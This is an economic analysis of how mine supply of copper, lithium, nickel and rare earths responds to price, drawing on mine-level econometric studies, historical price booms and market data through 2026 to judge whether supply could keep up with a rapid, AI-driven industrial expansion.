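Vertier and colleagues studied 318 mines in 43 countries that produced cobalt, copper, lead, molybdenum, nickel, platinum-group metals, silver or zinc from 2000 to 2019. For each mineral, they used world data from 1912 to 2019 and the same sign restrictions to find the part of each price change that came from demand for that mineral alone. They then measured how each mine's output changed over the next five years. In their regression, they compared each mine with its own average and removed the effects of anything that affected all the minerals in a given year, such as the financial crisis.

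A 1% price rise of this kind raised output by 0.26% in the same year, 0.52% a year later, 0.92% after three years and 0.67% after five. The average is a little over 0.5. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the one-year figure runs from about 0.05 to 1, and the five-year figure ranged from 0.13 to 1.02 when Vertier and colleagues varied the method.

The estimates may also understate how much supply would respond to a lasting boom. Only about half of a typical price rise remained after two years, so miners were often responding to a price that had already fallen back. When Vertier and colleagues allowed for this, the five-year elasticity rose to 1.57, though its standard error was 0.89.

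Copper, nickel and silver account for most of the average response. Silver mines responded within a year, but nickel mines' response became statistically significant only after three years, when the elasticity was 2.15. Vertier and colleagues found no significant response for lead, zinc or molybdenum. The figures for single metals are too noisy to use on their own. Copper's estimated elasticity is 1.79 after three years, −0.01 after four and 1.67 after five, and copper mines are unlikely to have expanded, shrunk back and then expanded again.

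Most of the observations come from mines that produce more than one of the eight minerals. A year after the price rise, the elasticity was about 1.2 for a mine's main mineral but 0.15 for its others. By-product output responded to the main mineral's price but not significantly to the by-product's own price. Cobalt is mostly a by-product of copper and nickel mining, so a forecast of its supply should start from the prices of those two metals.

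The response was also weaker for minerals whose output comes from only a few mines. The regression implies a one-year elasticity of nearly 0.8 for a market as fragmented as copper's and roughly zero for one as concentrated as cobalt's. Vertier and colleagues suggest that dominant producers may hold back output for strategic reasons. Mines near armed conflicts and mines with several owners also responded less at first, but these differences mostly faded after five years.

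The study contradicts itself about mines that produce many minerals. Its abstract and a later summary, *Estimating the price elasticity of critical mineral supply* (2025), report a weaker response from these mines, but the regression results show a stronger one, so the finding is best ignored.

### Why the mine-level estimates are higher

Vertier and colleagues find larger supply responses to price than most studies of national or world output do. They think aggregate data miss much of the variation between mines and so understate the response, as economists have found for oil. This is plausible, but they don't test it directly. Their estimates might also be larger because the mines in their sample are unusually responsive. The data cover about 65% of world copper output but only 20% to 40% for most of the other minerals, and they include few Chinese mines. Excluding those few mines barely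 changed the results, but that can't show how the Chinese mines missing from the data respond to price.

New mines do not explain the gap, because the mine-level estimates largely leave them out. The regression measures the percentage change in a mine's output from the year before the price rise, which cannot be calculated for a mine that had not yet opened. Vertier and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates mostly reflect how intensively companies work existing mines. The 20-year estimates of Boer and colleagues use world totals, which include new mines, so they are better suited to long forecasts.

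The mine data also contain no rare earths and too little lithium to analyse.

### Other methods and the gap for rare earths

*The Power of Prices*, by Bogmans, Pescatori and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2024), uses unexpected changes in individual countries' consumption instead of sign restrictions. A sudden jump in one large country's copper use moves the world price for reasons unrelated to mining elsewhere, so the response of producers can be used to estimate the elasticity of supply. With data from 1960 to 2021, the paper estimates copper's elasticity at −0.01 in the same year, 0.58 after one year and 0.94 after five.

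The same-year result suggests that copper output may hardly respond in the first few months. This is a useful check on Boer and colleagues, whose method ruled out an elasticity of zero. The five-year result is close to their 20-year estimate of 0.86. But Bogmans and colleagues chose among nine sets of instruments and rejected any that gave an elasticity with the wrong sign, which could make supply look more responsive than it is. Copper was also the only metal they studied that had a statistically significant response.

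The newest study, *Quantifying Demand Shocks in the Green and Digital Transition* (Bastianin, Rossini and Zoso, 2026), uses monthly data and measures demand for products that contain copper, nickel and cobalt by tracking Google searches such as "buy an electric car". A typical rise in this demand raised the copper price by 2.2% in the same month and by 3.2% three months later, while mine output initially rose by only 0.5%. The ratio of the same-month change in output to the change in price is about 0.25, though the uncertainty is wide. This demand accounted for 57% of the copper price movements that the study's model explained from December 2021 to June 2022, compared with 8% in the first half of 2009. New technologies can therefore move the price of a major metal well before they dominate its use. The searches mostly miss AI data centres, so the true effect may be larger.

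None of these studies gives an elasticity of supply for rare earths. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, calls their concentrated foreign supply "a capability problem rather than a price problem". If the obstacle is that few companies outside China can refine rare earths, a higher price will do little to increase supply until others learn how. The same paper cites a US Department of Energy estimate that doubling the price would cut the heavy rare earths in certain magnets by about 43%. That is equivalent to an elasticity of demand of about −0.8. It measures how much less manufacturers would use, so it doesn't tell us how much more mines and refineries would produce.

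For copper, most of the evidence fits an elasticity between 0 and 0.4 in the first year and between 0.5 and 0.9 after five years. The 20-year figure may be about 0.9, but 0.2 or 0.3 is also possible. For nickel and lithium, Boer and colleagues provide the best available figures, although the lithium market was tiny for most of the period they studied. For rare earths, any figure is an assumption. Dysprosium is mined together with other rare earths, much like a by-product, and its production is highly concentrated. Mine-level results for by-products and concentrated markets suggest a first-year elasticity between 0 and 0.15 for dysprosium.

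### From an elasticity to a price

With a constant elasticity of supply e, multiplying output by m requires the price to rise by this factor:

price multiple = m^(1/e)

| Elasticity of supply | Where it comes from | Output up 10% | Output doubles | Output quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Low assumption for rare earths | 2.6 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 0.2 | Copper, 20 years, world GDP version | 1.6 | 32 | 1,024 |
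| 0.4 | Copper, same year | 1.3 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 0.5 | Average of eight minerals, up to five years | 1.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.86 | Copper, 20 years | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 2 | Lithium, 20 years | 1.05 | 1.4 | 2 |

Doubling output takes a fourfold price at an elasticity of 0.5 and about a thousandfold price at 0.1.

Doubling yearly copper use in machinery, power systems and data centres would take about 14 million extra tonnes, half of current consumption. The price would have to rise 2.8-fold at the same-year elasticity of 0.4, or 1.6-fold at the 20-year elasticity of 0.86. Making 10 million humanoid robots would take about 11% of the current supply of NdPr. At an elasticity of 0.15, the price would have to double to increase supply by that much.

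For forecasts over many years, the formula needs a correction, because output also grows when the price doesn't. Miners find new deposits and improve their methods, so they can sell more at the same price. Copper output has grown more than a hundredfold since 1880. At an elasticity of 0.86, the formula would require the real price to have risen more than two-hundredfold, and nothing like that happened. If output would have grown by a factor of g without any change in the real price, then:

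price multiple = (m ÷ g)^(1/e)

Background growth explains most of the modest rise in the copper price in the net-zero scenario. At 2.5% a year, copper output grows 1.64-fold in 20 years even if the price stays constant. To double, output has to be only 22% higher than that, which requires a price rise of about 26%. Boer and colleagues forecast a somewhat larger rise of about a third, partly because demand in the scenario rises fastest in the early years. In a single year, background growth adds only 2.5%, so doubling output at an elasticity of 0.4 still requires the price to rise to 5.3 times its starting level.

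### Why the result is not a forecast

The estimates come from small shocks. In the mine-level study, copper-specific demand typically changed the copper price by about 3%, and many different supply curves predict nearly the same response to a change that small. Suppose the elasticity is 0.1 at today's price. If it stays constant, output doubles when the price reaches 1,024 times today's level. If the supply curve is a straight line instead, output doubles at 11 times today's price. Both curves predict that a 3% price rise will increase output by about 0.3%, so the data can't show which is right.

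Even the net-zero scenario differs substantially from past experience. Boer and colleagues measured the difference on a scale from 0.5 (none) to 1, and copper scored 0.90 for a doubling spread over 20 years. A doubling in one year would be far outside anything in their data.

The real supply curve probably gets steeper as mines approach full capacity. In *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a study of lithium mines and refineries, the cost per tonne rises as a mine uses more of its capacity. Once the mills and trucks are working around the clock, a higher price adds almost no output until more are built. How much supply responds to price therefore depends on how much capacity is idle at the start. When the lithium price hit a low in June 2025, nearly half of production was unprofitable, according to S&P Global, and several mines had already shut. Reopening such mines can provide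 a quick, one-time increase in output.

Supply becomes more elastic over time, but if demand doubles every year, it will have doubled ten times before a copper mine opens ten years after a price rise. The short-run elasticity therefore applies to the latest doubling, and the long-run elasticity only to demand that investors expected many years earlier.

All these estimates also concern demand for one metal at a time. A copper company that wants to expand can hire engineers and buy trucks that might otherwise have gone to a nickel mine. In an industrial explosion, every metal would be in demand at once, and mines would compete for the same people and equipment. That would make supply less responsive than in the past. Robots that could build and operate mines would make it more responsive, since miners could produce more at any given price. The past elasticities come from a time before such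 robots, so we can't tell from them which effect would be larger.

Finally, the formula gives the price at which producers would supply a certain amount, and buyers may not be willing to pay it. If demand doubles at any given price, and both elasticities are constant, the market settles at:

price multiple = 2^(1/(elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand, ignoring its minus sign))

If demand doubles, with an elasticity of supply of 0.1 and an elasticity of demand of −0.3, the price rises 5.7-fold and output rises by only 19%. The price never rises a thousandfold, because buyers give up most of the extra metal long before that. With an elasticity of supply of 0.5, the price rises 2.4-fold and output grows by 54%. An absurdly high calculated price usually means that the growth would not happen on schedule.

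### Common misuses

Several mistakes are easy to recognise in a forecast:

| Misuse | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Using a long-run elasticity for a short forecast | The elasticity comes without a number of years, or copper output doubles within a year at little more than twice the price |
| Dividing the percentage rise in output by the elasticity when the change is large | At an elasticity of 0.5, a doubling takes a threefold price instead of a fourfold one |
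| Treating all growth as a response to price | A doubling of copper output over 20 years takes a 2.2-fold price, with no allowance for background growth |
| Taking the elasticity from a plain regression | The figure is close to zero or negative, and the author doesn't explain how they separated demand from supply |
| Misreading an elasticity written as "50%" | Output rises by half whatever the size of the price change |
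| Applying an average elasticity to a by-product | Cobalt output rises with the cobalt price, and the forecast ignores copper and nickel |
| Confusing demand with supply | Dysprosium that magnet makers save appears as extra production |

Selective choice of an estimate is harder to spot, because each figure may come from a respectable study. An author can make copper look plentiful by citing the five-year elasticity of 0.94, at which output doubles when the price roughly doubles, or scarce by citing the 20-year elasticity of 0.20, at which output doubles only when the price is 32 times as high. A forecast that holds at only one of these values depends more on the choice of elasticity than on any assumption about robots.

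## Copper: what past price booms show

Econometric estimates of copper's supply elasticity are based mostly on price changes of a few per cent, whereas an industrial explosion would multiply demand. The great price booms are a closer comparison. In the most recent complete boom, led by China, the real price of copper quadrupled within five years and mine output rose by 13%.

### How economists date supercycles

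Copper prices jump around from year to year, so economists use a band-pass filter to find the slower movements. The filter treats a price series as a sum of waves and sorts them by length. Erten and Ocampo (2013), in *Super Cycles of Commodity Prices Since the Mid-Nineteenth Century*, applied one to commodity prices from 1865 to 2010, measured relative to the price of manufactured goods:

log of real price = trend (waves longer than 70 years) + supercycle (20 to 70 years) + shorter movements

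They found four supercycles of 30 to 40 years, in which prices swung 20% to 40% above and below the trend. For metals alone, Ocampo's presentation of the same name (2013) gives these dates:

| Metals supercycle | Peak | Rise to the peak | Fall after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1921 | 1916 | 106% | 70% |
| 1921–1945 | 1929 | 67% | 52% |
| 1945–1999 | 1956 | 98% | 47% |
| From 1999 | 2007 | 202% | data end in 2010 |

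Jacks (2013) used the same kind of filter on 40 commodities in *From Boom to Bust* and got different dates. Two complete cycles ran from 1903 to 1932 and from 1965 to 1996, and a third began in 1996 and peaked in 2010. Jacks's index includes oil and farm products, which partly explains the difference. Jacks links the cycles to the industrialisation of the United States, the rebuilding of Europe and Japan, and the rise of China.

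A filter that keeps waves of 20 to 70 years will find some even in a random walk, so these dates are no evidence that another boom is due. Jacks warns against reading any regularity into them. The method also works badly at the end of the data. When Jacks stopped the series in 2010, the estimated trend for that year was 16% higher than in the full series, and the filter could not date the peak. Jacks's annual update of *From boom to bust*, with prices up to 2023, identifies three complete cycles. The trade press is already asking about the next one. Wachman (2026) answers "Not so fast!" in *Is the supercycle back?*, and the filter will need years of further prices to show whether a new cycle has begun.

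### Demand or supply

Erten and Ocampo find that non-oil commodity prices follow world GDP, and conclude that demand drives the supercycles. In Ocampo's figures, the supercycles in metal prices and world GDP have a correlation of 0.73. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two smooth series with only four waves each can easily line up by chance.

A better test comes from Jacks and Stuermer (2018), in *What Drives Commodity Price Booms and Busts?*. They studied 15 commodities, including copper, from 1870 to 2015, and separated the shocks by how long their effects last:

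- A shock to demand for commodities in general can permanently change both world GDP and output of the commodity.
- A supply shock, such as a strike or a cartel, can permanently change output of the commodity but not world GDP.
- Whatever remains has no permanent effect on either. It includes stockpiling and sudden demand for one commodity, such as the zinc that the United States needed in the 1980s for a new penny.

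General demand accounted for 31% of price movements, supply for 20% and the remainder for 49%. Supply's share fell from 24% between the world wars to 18% after World War II. The remainder contains other demand as well as everything the model cannot explain. Jacks and Stuermer's claim that demand strongly dominates depends on counting all of it as demand.

Their assumption that demand aimed at one commodity never permanently raises its output is also questionable. Boer and colleagues, including Stuermer, later estimated that such demand raises copper output by 0.86% after 20 years for each 1% increase in its price. If that estimate is right, the earlier model probably misclassified some demand shocks as supply shocks.

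The most important finding for a growth forecast is that a demand shock affects prices for up to 15 years and a supply shock for up to five. *150 Years of Boom and Bust* (Stuermer, 2018) reports this for copper, lead, tin and zinc from 1840 to 2014. Prices returned to a stable or declining trend after every past boom, but 15 years is longer than the period most forecasts of an industrial explosion cover.

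### The boom of the 2000s

The table tracks copper from its price low in 2002. Prices are yearly averages from FRED's *Global price of Copper* (2025), adjusted for US consumer price inflation. The Chilean figures come from the *Anuario de Estadísticas del Cobre y Otros Minerales 1997-2016* (2017), the yearbook of Cochilco, Chile's state copper commission.

| Year | Price per tonne (2002 dollars) | World mine output (million t) | Chilean output (million t) |
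|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1,560 | 13.6 | 4.6 |
| 2003 | 1,740 | 13.8 | 4.9 |
| 2004 | 2,730 | 14.7 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 3,390 | 15.0 | 5.3 |
| 2006 | 6,010 | 15.1 | 5.4 |
| 2007 | 6,190 | 15.4 | 5.6 |
| 2011 | 7,060 | 16.1 | 5.3 |
| 2012 | 6,240 | 16.7 | 5.4 |
| 2015 | 4,180 | 19.2 | 5.8 |
| 2016 | 3,650 | 20.1 | 5.6 |

Copper output responded quickly at first, rising by 0.9 million tonnes in 2004. More than half of that came from Chile, where production had dropped in 2002, so some of the increase was probably old capacity coming back into use. Chile produced no more copper in 2012 than in 2004, although the real price had more than doubled in between.

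We can calculate the elasticity that these figures imply if we treat all growth in output as a response to the price:

implied elasticity = log of output multiple ÷ log of price multiple

| Period | Price multiple | Output multiple | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, 2002–2004 | 1.7 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| 5 years, 2002–2007 | 4.0 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| 10 years, 2002–2012 | 4.0 | 1.23 | 0.15 |

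These are far below the econometric estimates for copper, which range from 0.5 to 0.9 after five years. The boom did lead to a lot of new copper production, but late. World output grew by 2.5% a year from 2002 to 2007, by 1.5% a year over the next five years, and then by 4.7% a year from 2012 to 2016. Engineering & Mining Journal attributes the 625,000-tonne increase in 2012 to projects that companies had approved in earlier years and that reached the market together. In 2016, a large new mine and several expansions added 653,000 tonnes in Peru alone.

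More than half of the copper output added between 2002 and 2016 came in the last four years of that period. This surge began about a year after the yearly average price peaked in 2011. But investors had already seen prices near that peak in 2006, and most of the new supply arrived six to ten years after that. By 2016, the real price had fallen to about half its peak.

### What distorts the result

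The choice of dates can change the answer completely:

| Period | Price multiple | Output multiple | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | 4.0 | 1.23 | 0.15 |
| 2002–2016 | 2.3 | 1.48 | 0.46 |
| 2002–2024 | 3.4 | 1.69 | 0.43 |
| 2006–2016 | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.57 |

Ending the period in 2016 triples the elasticity, because by then the new mines had opened and the price had dropped. Starting in 2006 makes the elasticity negative, because output rose while the price fell. The period from 2002 to 2024 is the least misleading of the four, since it leaves time for mines to open and neither end is close to the 2011 price peak. But it starts at a low point in the price, which makes the price rise look large and the elasticity small.

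Background growth has the opposite effect on the figures, because some of the increase in output would have happened without the boom. Copper output has grown by about 2.5% a year since 1990, equivalent to 28% over ten years. Subtracting all of that growth would overcorrect, because the 2.5% includes output from mines that the boom paid for. It would leave no response to price at all, since output grew by only 23% from 2002 to 2012.

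In the two decades before the boom, from 1982 to 2002, the real price of copper fell by 44%, yet output grew by 3% a year, faster than in the ten years of high prices that followed. The cost of producing copper must have been falling in the earlier period, and it must have fallen more slowly or stopped falling during the boom. Two likely reasons are rising input costs and poorer ore.

Mines run on diesel, steel, tyres and skilled labour, which other industries wanted at the same time. Ocampo finds that the real price of crude oil rose by 466% during an upswing from 1998 to 2008. If the cost of building and running mines doubled relative to consumer prices between 2002 and 2012, the copper price only doubled relative to those costs, and the implied elasticity would be 0.30 instead of 0.15. The higher figure better measures how miners respond to profit. But the lower one may be the better guide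 for a forecast in which every industry expands at once, because mines' costs would rise again in the same way.

When ore grades fall, output figures understate some of the miners' effort. If the grade at a mine drops from 1% copper to 0.8%, the mine has to process 25% more ore to keep its output level. An owner who expanded the mill by a quarter would then appear not to have responded to the price. Lower grades at several leading mines helped to reduce Chilean output in 2016. However, a high price also makes it worthwhile to process poor ore otherwise left in the ground, so correcting for the whole decline in grades would remove an effect that would recur in any future boom.

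With these adjustments, the true ten-year response of copper supply could plausibly have been 0.3 or 0.4. That is well above the raw figure but below most econometric estimates, and it is still slow.

### The fastest growth on record

Since 1900, world mine output has never come close to the growth rates in forecasts of an industrial explosion:

| Case | Growth per year | Multiple after ten years |
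|---|---|---|
| Copper, 2002–2012 | 2.1% | 1.2 |
| Copper, 1907–1917 | 7.1% | 2.0 |
| Copper, 1932–1942 | 11% | 2.8 |
| Doubling every four years | 19% | 5.7 |
| Doubling every two years | 41% | 32 |
| Doubling every year | 100% | 1,024 |

Copper output grew fastest in the ten years from 1932, but that growth started during the Depression, when output had fallen to less than half its 1929 level. From 1929 to 1942, output grew only 2.2% a year. The fastest ten-year growth that did not start in a slump was from 1907 to 1917, a period that ended during World War I.

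Copper output more than doubled between 1921 and 1923, from 558,000 tonnes to 1.27 million, while the real US price rose by just 22%. Miners had cut production by more than 60% between 1918 and 1921, so they could reopen what they had closed, and output in 1923 was still below the wartime level. Growth this fast depends on idle mines, which an industrial explosion would use up in its first year or two.

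The early twentieth century also offers some support for the optimists. Between 1900 and 1929, copper output nearly quadrupled while the real US price fell by 45%. Companies had learned to mine huge bodies of low-grade ore in open pits, and this cheaper method increased supply more than any price boom has since. Robots that made mines much cheaper to build and run could have a similar effect, though output grew by only about 5% a year even during that earlier transformation.

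Percentage growth can look high just because an industry is small. Measured in tonnes, output in these figures grew fastest from 2012 to 2016, by an average of 850,000 tonnes a year. Doubling copper use in machinery, power systems and data centres would require another 14 million tonnes a year, and at that pace mines would take more than 16 years to add it. This estimate assumes that each machine needs as much copper as it does now and that all the extra metal comes from mines.

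### The market in 2026

Copper averaged about $9,700 a tonne on the London Metal Exchange in 2025, according to Flanagan. Wachman reports a record of $13,387 on 16 January 2026, and the price passed $14,000 later that month. In its review of the second quarter, Morningstar (2026) put the price at around $6.50 a pound, or $14,300 a tonne. That is somewhat above the 2011 average, even after adjusting for inflation, and far above what most mines spend to produce a tonne.

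Copper mine output barely changed in 2025. Flanagan estimates it at 23 million tonnes in both 2024 and 2025. JM Financial's *World Copper mine output up 1% in 2025, refined production gains 4.2%* (2026) reports growth of about 1%, using data from the intergovernmental International Copper Study Group. Accidents held output back. Kamoa-Kakula in the Democratic Republic of Congo lost production after an incident in May, and a mudslide stopped work at Grasberg in Indonesia in September. Indonesian output fell by 30% over the year. SMM's *Overview of Q4 Copper Production of Global Top 20 Miners* (2026) shows fourth-quarter production at Freeport-McMoRan, Grasberg's operator, down 38.5% from a year earlier. The ten largest mines supply more than a fifth of the world's copper, according to *RANKED*, so trouble at one or two of them can offset a year's growth.

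Forecasters expected only a small copper deficit in 2026. *RANKED* cites a Study Group forecast of 150,000 tonnes. Cochilco's *Informe de tendencias del mercado del cobre* (2025) predicted a deficit of 165,000 tonnes, about 0.6% of consumption, even with mine output recovering to 23.8 million tonnes. A deficit that small should not raise the price by almost half. Even if the elasticities of supply and demand added up to only 0.1, the price would rise by about 6%.

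Stockpiling explains some of the rest. Traders expected US tariffs on copper and shipped metal into the country ahead of them. According to Flanagan, US imports of refined copper nearly doubled in 2025 and stocks rose from 123,000 to 450,000 tonnes, an increase about twice the deficit forecast for 2026. Morningstar mentions tariffs and mine problems as well as optimism about AI, and adds that Chinese copper imports were falling. The recent price rise is therefore poor evidence of an AI-driven demand shock. An elasticity calculated from that rise and flat mine output would mix the effects of lost supply and stockpiling with those of demand.

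New projects are expected to raise copper output modestly. Cochilco's *Proyección de la producción de cobre en Chile* (2024) projected that output in Chile, the largest producer, would rise from 5.25 million tonnes in 2023 to a peak of 6.07 million in 2027, then fall to 5.54 million by 2034. Chile is already behind this projection, which put 2025 output at 5.76 million tonnes. Flanagan estimates it was 5.3 million. A new mine opened in Arizona in 2025, and the trade publication Mining Technology expects larger ones around 2029 and 2030 to help raise US output to 2.16 million tonnes by 2035. That would more than double US production but add only about 5% to world production.

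### The projected shortfall

S&P Global projects that copper demand will reach 42 million tonnes by 2040 and that supply, unless it expands meaningfully, will be about 32 million, a shortfall of 10 million. The supply projection combines scrap from discarded products, known projects weighted by how likely they are to go ahead, and today's mines, whose output declines as they age.

Economists have a standard reply to such gaps, which Jacks traces through decades of argument about scarcity. In each boom, many people conclude that the world is running out of raw materials, and the high price then brings out new supply. The price rise that would close the 10-million-tonne gap depends on both elasticities:

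price multiple = (projected demand ÷ projected supply)^(1 ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand, ignoring its minus sign))

With an elasticity of supply of 0.5 and an elasticity of demand of −0.3, the price has to rise about 40% above the level assumed in the two projections. Producers then supply nearly 6 million tonnes more, and buyers buy about 4 million tonnes less. If the elasticity of supply is only 0.2, the price rises by about 70%, and buyers buy over 6 million tonnes less. Either price rise would be expensive for the car industry, but copper would still be available to buyers willing to pay the higher price.

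The reply is convincing for 2040. If supply again took six to ten years to respond, high prices in 2026 would bring new copper between 2032 and 2036. S&P also forecasts demand growth of only 2.7% a year, close to the 2.4% a year by which mine output grew between 2002 and 2024. Philibert and Arndt (2025), in *Re-evaluating Copper Supply*, likewise see nothing unusual in the growth that most analysts expect. They think the real risk is how fast mining can expand. If industry doubled several times before 2032, higher prices would still balance supply and demand, but mostly by forcing buyers to use less copper.

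### Scrap

Recycling supplied about a third of the 27 million tonnes of copper the world used in 2023, according to Philibert and Arndt, and recycled copper is as good as newly mined copper. A high price might seem able to bring far more of it to market within months.

However, the supply of much of this scrap cannot respond to prices. New scrap is factory offcuts, so its quantity depends on how much copper factories use. Only old scrap, from discarded products, replaces mined metal. Flanagan estimates that the United States recovered 760,000 tonnes of copper from new scrap in 2025 and 160,000 from old.

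Copper recovery from old scrap has not always risen during price booms. When the real US price rose by about half between 1915 and 1916, recovery from old scrap in the United States rose by 45%. Between 2002 and 2007, the price quadrupled, but recovery fell from 208,000 to 150,000 tonnes. These figures cover only scrap processed in the United States. Dealers may have sold more scrap to China, so world recovery may not have fallen. In 2025, Cochilco expected scrap to become less available in 2026, despite high prices.

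Rapid growth would reduce the share of copper demand that recycling can meet, because scrap comes from products made when the economy was smaller. Suppose copper products last 25 years. If copper use has grown by 2.5% a year, the products discarded each year contain 54% as much copper as the products made that year. If copper use then doubled every year for four years, that figure would fall to about 4%.

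Owners could also scrap products containing copper early. Miners had extracted about 600 million tonnes of copper by 2015, and a large part of it is still in buildings, cables and machines. If a very high price led owners to scrap 5% of that amount, they would supply 30 million tonnes, more than a year of mine output. They could supply that copper only once, and the wiring they removed would have to be replaced.

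### Aluminium in place of copper

Aluminium is the main substitute for copper in electrical uses. An aluminium wire conducts 61% as well as a copper wire of the same thickness, so an aluminium cable needs 1.64 times the cross-section (1 ÷ 0.61) to carry the same current with the same losses. That makes it 28% wider. But aluminium has about a third of copper's density, so even with the thicker cable, half a tonne of aluminium can replace a tonne of copper.

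On metal costs alone, aluminium is the cheaper conductor whenever a tonne of it costs less than two tonnes of copper. It normally costs less even tonne for tonne, so price would have favoured it long before the present boom. Copper remains in use mostly because space is limited and equipment is difficult to redesign. Philibert and Arndt note that grid companies already use aluminium routinely in overhead high-voltage lines and large cables, where thickness hardly matters. Space is much tighter in a compact motor, such as the one in a robot's elbow, where thicker wire leaves room for fewer turns.

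The easiest savings are therefore in grids and buildings. Flanagan also lists car radiators, refrigeration tubes and electrical equipment as uses where aluminium can replace copper, while optical fibre replaces it in telecommunications and plastic replaces it in plumbing. Philibert and Arndt cite a study from the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which a 20% cut in the copper used in buildings lowers total demand by 5.4% in 2050. That saving is about as much as two years of ordinary growth in copper demand would add.

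It is hard to tell how much a price boom makes manufacturers switch from copper to other materials. US copper consumption fell by 12% between 2002 and 2007 as the price quadrupled. Switching to aluminium and plastic probably accounts for only part of that drop, because factories were also moving to China. Even if switching caused the whole drop, a quadrupled price would have reduced copper use by 12% in five years.

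Substitution could go much further if companies redesigned their products, and with plenty of AI engineers they might do so quickly. Replacing 10 million tonnes of copper a year would take 5 million tonnes of aluminium, about 7% of current world production. Aluminium smelters would then need to expand, competing with the rest of the growing economy for large amounts of electricity.

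## Lithium and nickel: how fast supply has grown

World lithium output grew about ninefold in ten years, from about 32,500 tonnes in 2015 (implied by the producer shares in IISD's *Commodity Profile Lithium*, 2026) to 290,000 tonnes in 2025 (USGS). It doubled every 3.2 years on average, whereas copper output has not tripled in any decade since 1900. Nickel output grew more slowly overall, but Indonesia, which now mines two-thirds of it, more than tripled its production in five years. These two metals are the best modern evidence that mining can keep up with very fast growth in demand.

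### Two lithium booms

The first boom began when China subsidised electric cars. The price of battery-grade lithium carbonate, a refined compound that battery makers buy, rose from about $6,500 a tonne in 2015 to $17,000 in 2018. Western Australia had one working lithium mine at the start and at least six by the end. These mines produce a concentrate of spodumene, a hard-rock mineral, and ship it to refineries in China. World lithium output nearly tripled in three years, although some of the increase was raw ore that piled up because refineries couldn't process it.

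China then cut its subsidies, and the price slumped. In the last quarter of 2019, one Australian miner sold its concentrate for $521 a tonne, 14.5% less than in the previous quarter, according to *Australia's Mineral Resources flags lower lithium sale price at WA project*. Several mines closed or cut back, and world output fell 13% between 2018 and 2020.

Demand rose sharply just afterwards. Carmakers installed 1.2 billion kWh of batteries in electric vehicles in 2025, more than seven times as much as in 2020, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Lithium carbonate averaged $63,700 a tonne in 2022, about eight times its 2020 price. Miners responded, but much of the new supply arrived after the price had collapsed. The price averaged $9,000 a tonne in 2025.

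The table uses rounded figures from successive USGS yearbooks, with prices adjusted for US consumer price inflation. The implied elasticities use the same formula as those for copper.

| Period | Price multiple | Output multiple | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, 2015–2018 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 years, 2020–2022 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 years, 2020–2023 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 years, 2020–2025 | 0.9 | 3.5 | negative |

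The first boom fits the high elasticities that Boer and colleagues estimated for lithium, but the second does not, at least at first. Output in the second boom grew by about a third each year, very fast for mining, but demand grew faster, so the price rose sevenfold. The low elasticity for 2020–2022 suggests that mines had little idle capacity left.

The calculation doesn't give a meaningful elasticity for 2025, because output was much higher and the real price slightly lower. USGS attributes part of that year's 31% increase in output to the high prices of 2021 to early 2023. If we compare 2025 output with the peak price of 2022, the elasticity is about 0.6. That probably understates the response, since the peak was brief and a lower price would have been enough to pay for most of the new mines.

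### Lithium prices in 2025 and 2026

Low prices made companies cautious again. Lithium specialists cut their investment by around 40% in 2025, according to the IEA, although demand had been growing by about 25% a year. Mines still produced 27,000 tonnes more that year than the world used.

The price then rose again. Australian spodumene went from $600 a tonne in June 2025 to more than $2,000 in February 2026, according to Future Mining's *Lithium lifts off*. Demand for grid-storage batteries had surged, but supply had also fallen. Jianxiawo, one Chinese mine that suspended production, accounted for about 3% of world supply. The episode therefore can't be used to estimate an elasticity.

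An idle mine can be restarted quickly. The Bald Hill lithium mine in Western Australia, which opened during the 2018 boom, shut in November 2024. It reopened in June 2026, according to S&P Global, within about a year of the lithium price's low point.

Lithium carbonate futures peaked in mid-May 2026 at about $30,000 a tonne and had fallen 55.9% to $13,263 by 3 December, according to Vedomosti's *Цены на литий упали более чем вдвое с мая* (2026). Traders were reacting to the supply they expected in 2027, when Australian mines will expand and suspended Chinese mines may reopen. There was no glut at the time. Stocks in the Chinese supply chain shrank from 204,000 tonnes at the end of May to 96,000 at the end of October, according to Eastmoney's 2027 outlook, *锂矿供给放量，锂价还能撑住吗* (2026).

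The forecasts in that outlook also differ widely, even for one year ahead. The data provider Mysteel expects a shortage of 84,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate equivalent in 2027, while the brokerage Guotai Junan Futures expects a surplus of 267,000. The difference is about an eighth of world demand. S&P Global expects a surplus of 163,000 tonnes, but calculates that Zimbabwe could turn it into a small shortage by enforcing a planned ban on exports of lithium concentrate.

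### Why lithium supply grew so quickly

Brine, which Boer and colleagues give as one reason for lithium's high elasticity, can't explain most of the recent growth. According to a Modern Mining (2026) forecast, hard-rock mines will supply 69% of the world's lithium in 2026. Brine also has to evaporate in ponds for a year or more, and new sites have been slow to open. Mining Technology reports that three new Argentine brine projects started production between December 2024 and September 2025, two to three years after the price peaked.

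The hard-rock mines could start sooner because geologists already knew where the ore was. Many Australian deposits were at or near old tantalum mines that already had roads, pits and permits. The ore lies close to the surface, and a basic plant only has to crush it and separate the heavy spodumene from lighter rock. Chinese refineries did the difficult chemistry. Chinese companies also bought deposits in Zimbabwe and Mali that smaller firms had already explored, and built plants there with equipment and crews from China.

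The table gives some of the shortest times on record for lithium and nickel, with one slow project for comparison.

| Project | Start | First production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald Hill, Australia (lithium) | decision to build, mid-2017 | March 2018 | under 1 year |
| Arcadia, Zimbabwe (lithium) | purchase by Huayou Cobalt, April 2022 | March 2023 | 11 months |
| Kathleen Valley, Australia (lithium) | decision to build, June 2022 | July 2024 | 2 years |
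| Morowali, Indonesia (nickel pig iron) | construction, mid-2013 | early 2015 | under 2 years |
| Huayue, Indonesia (nickel acid leaching) | construction, early 2020 | late 2021 | under 2 years |
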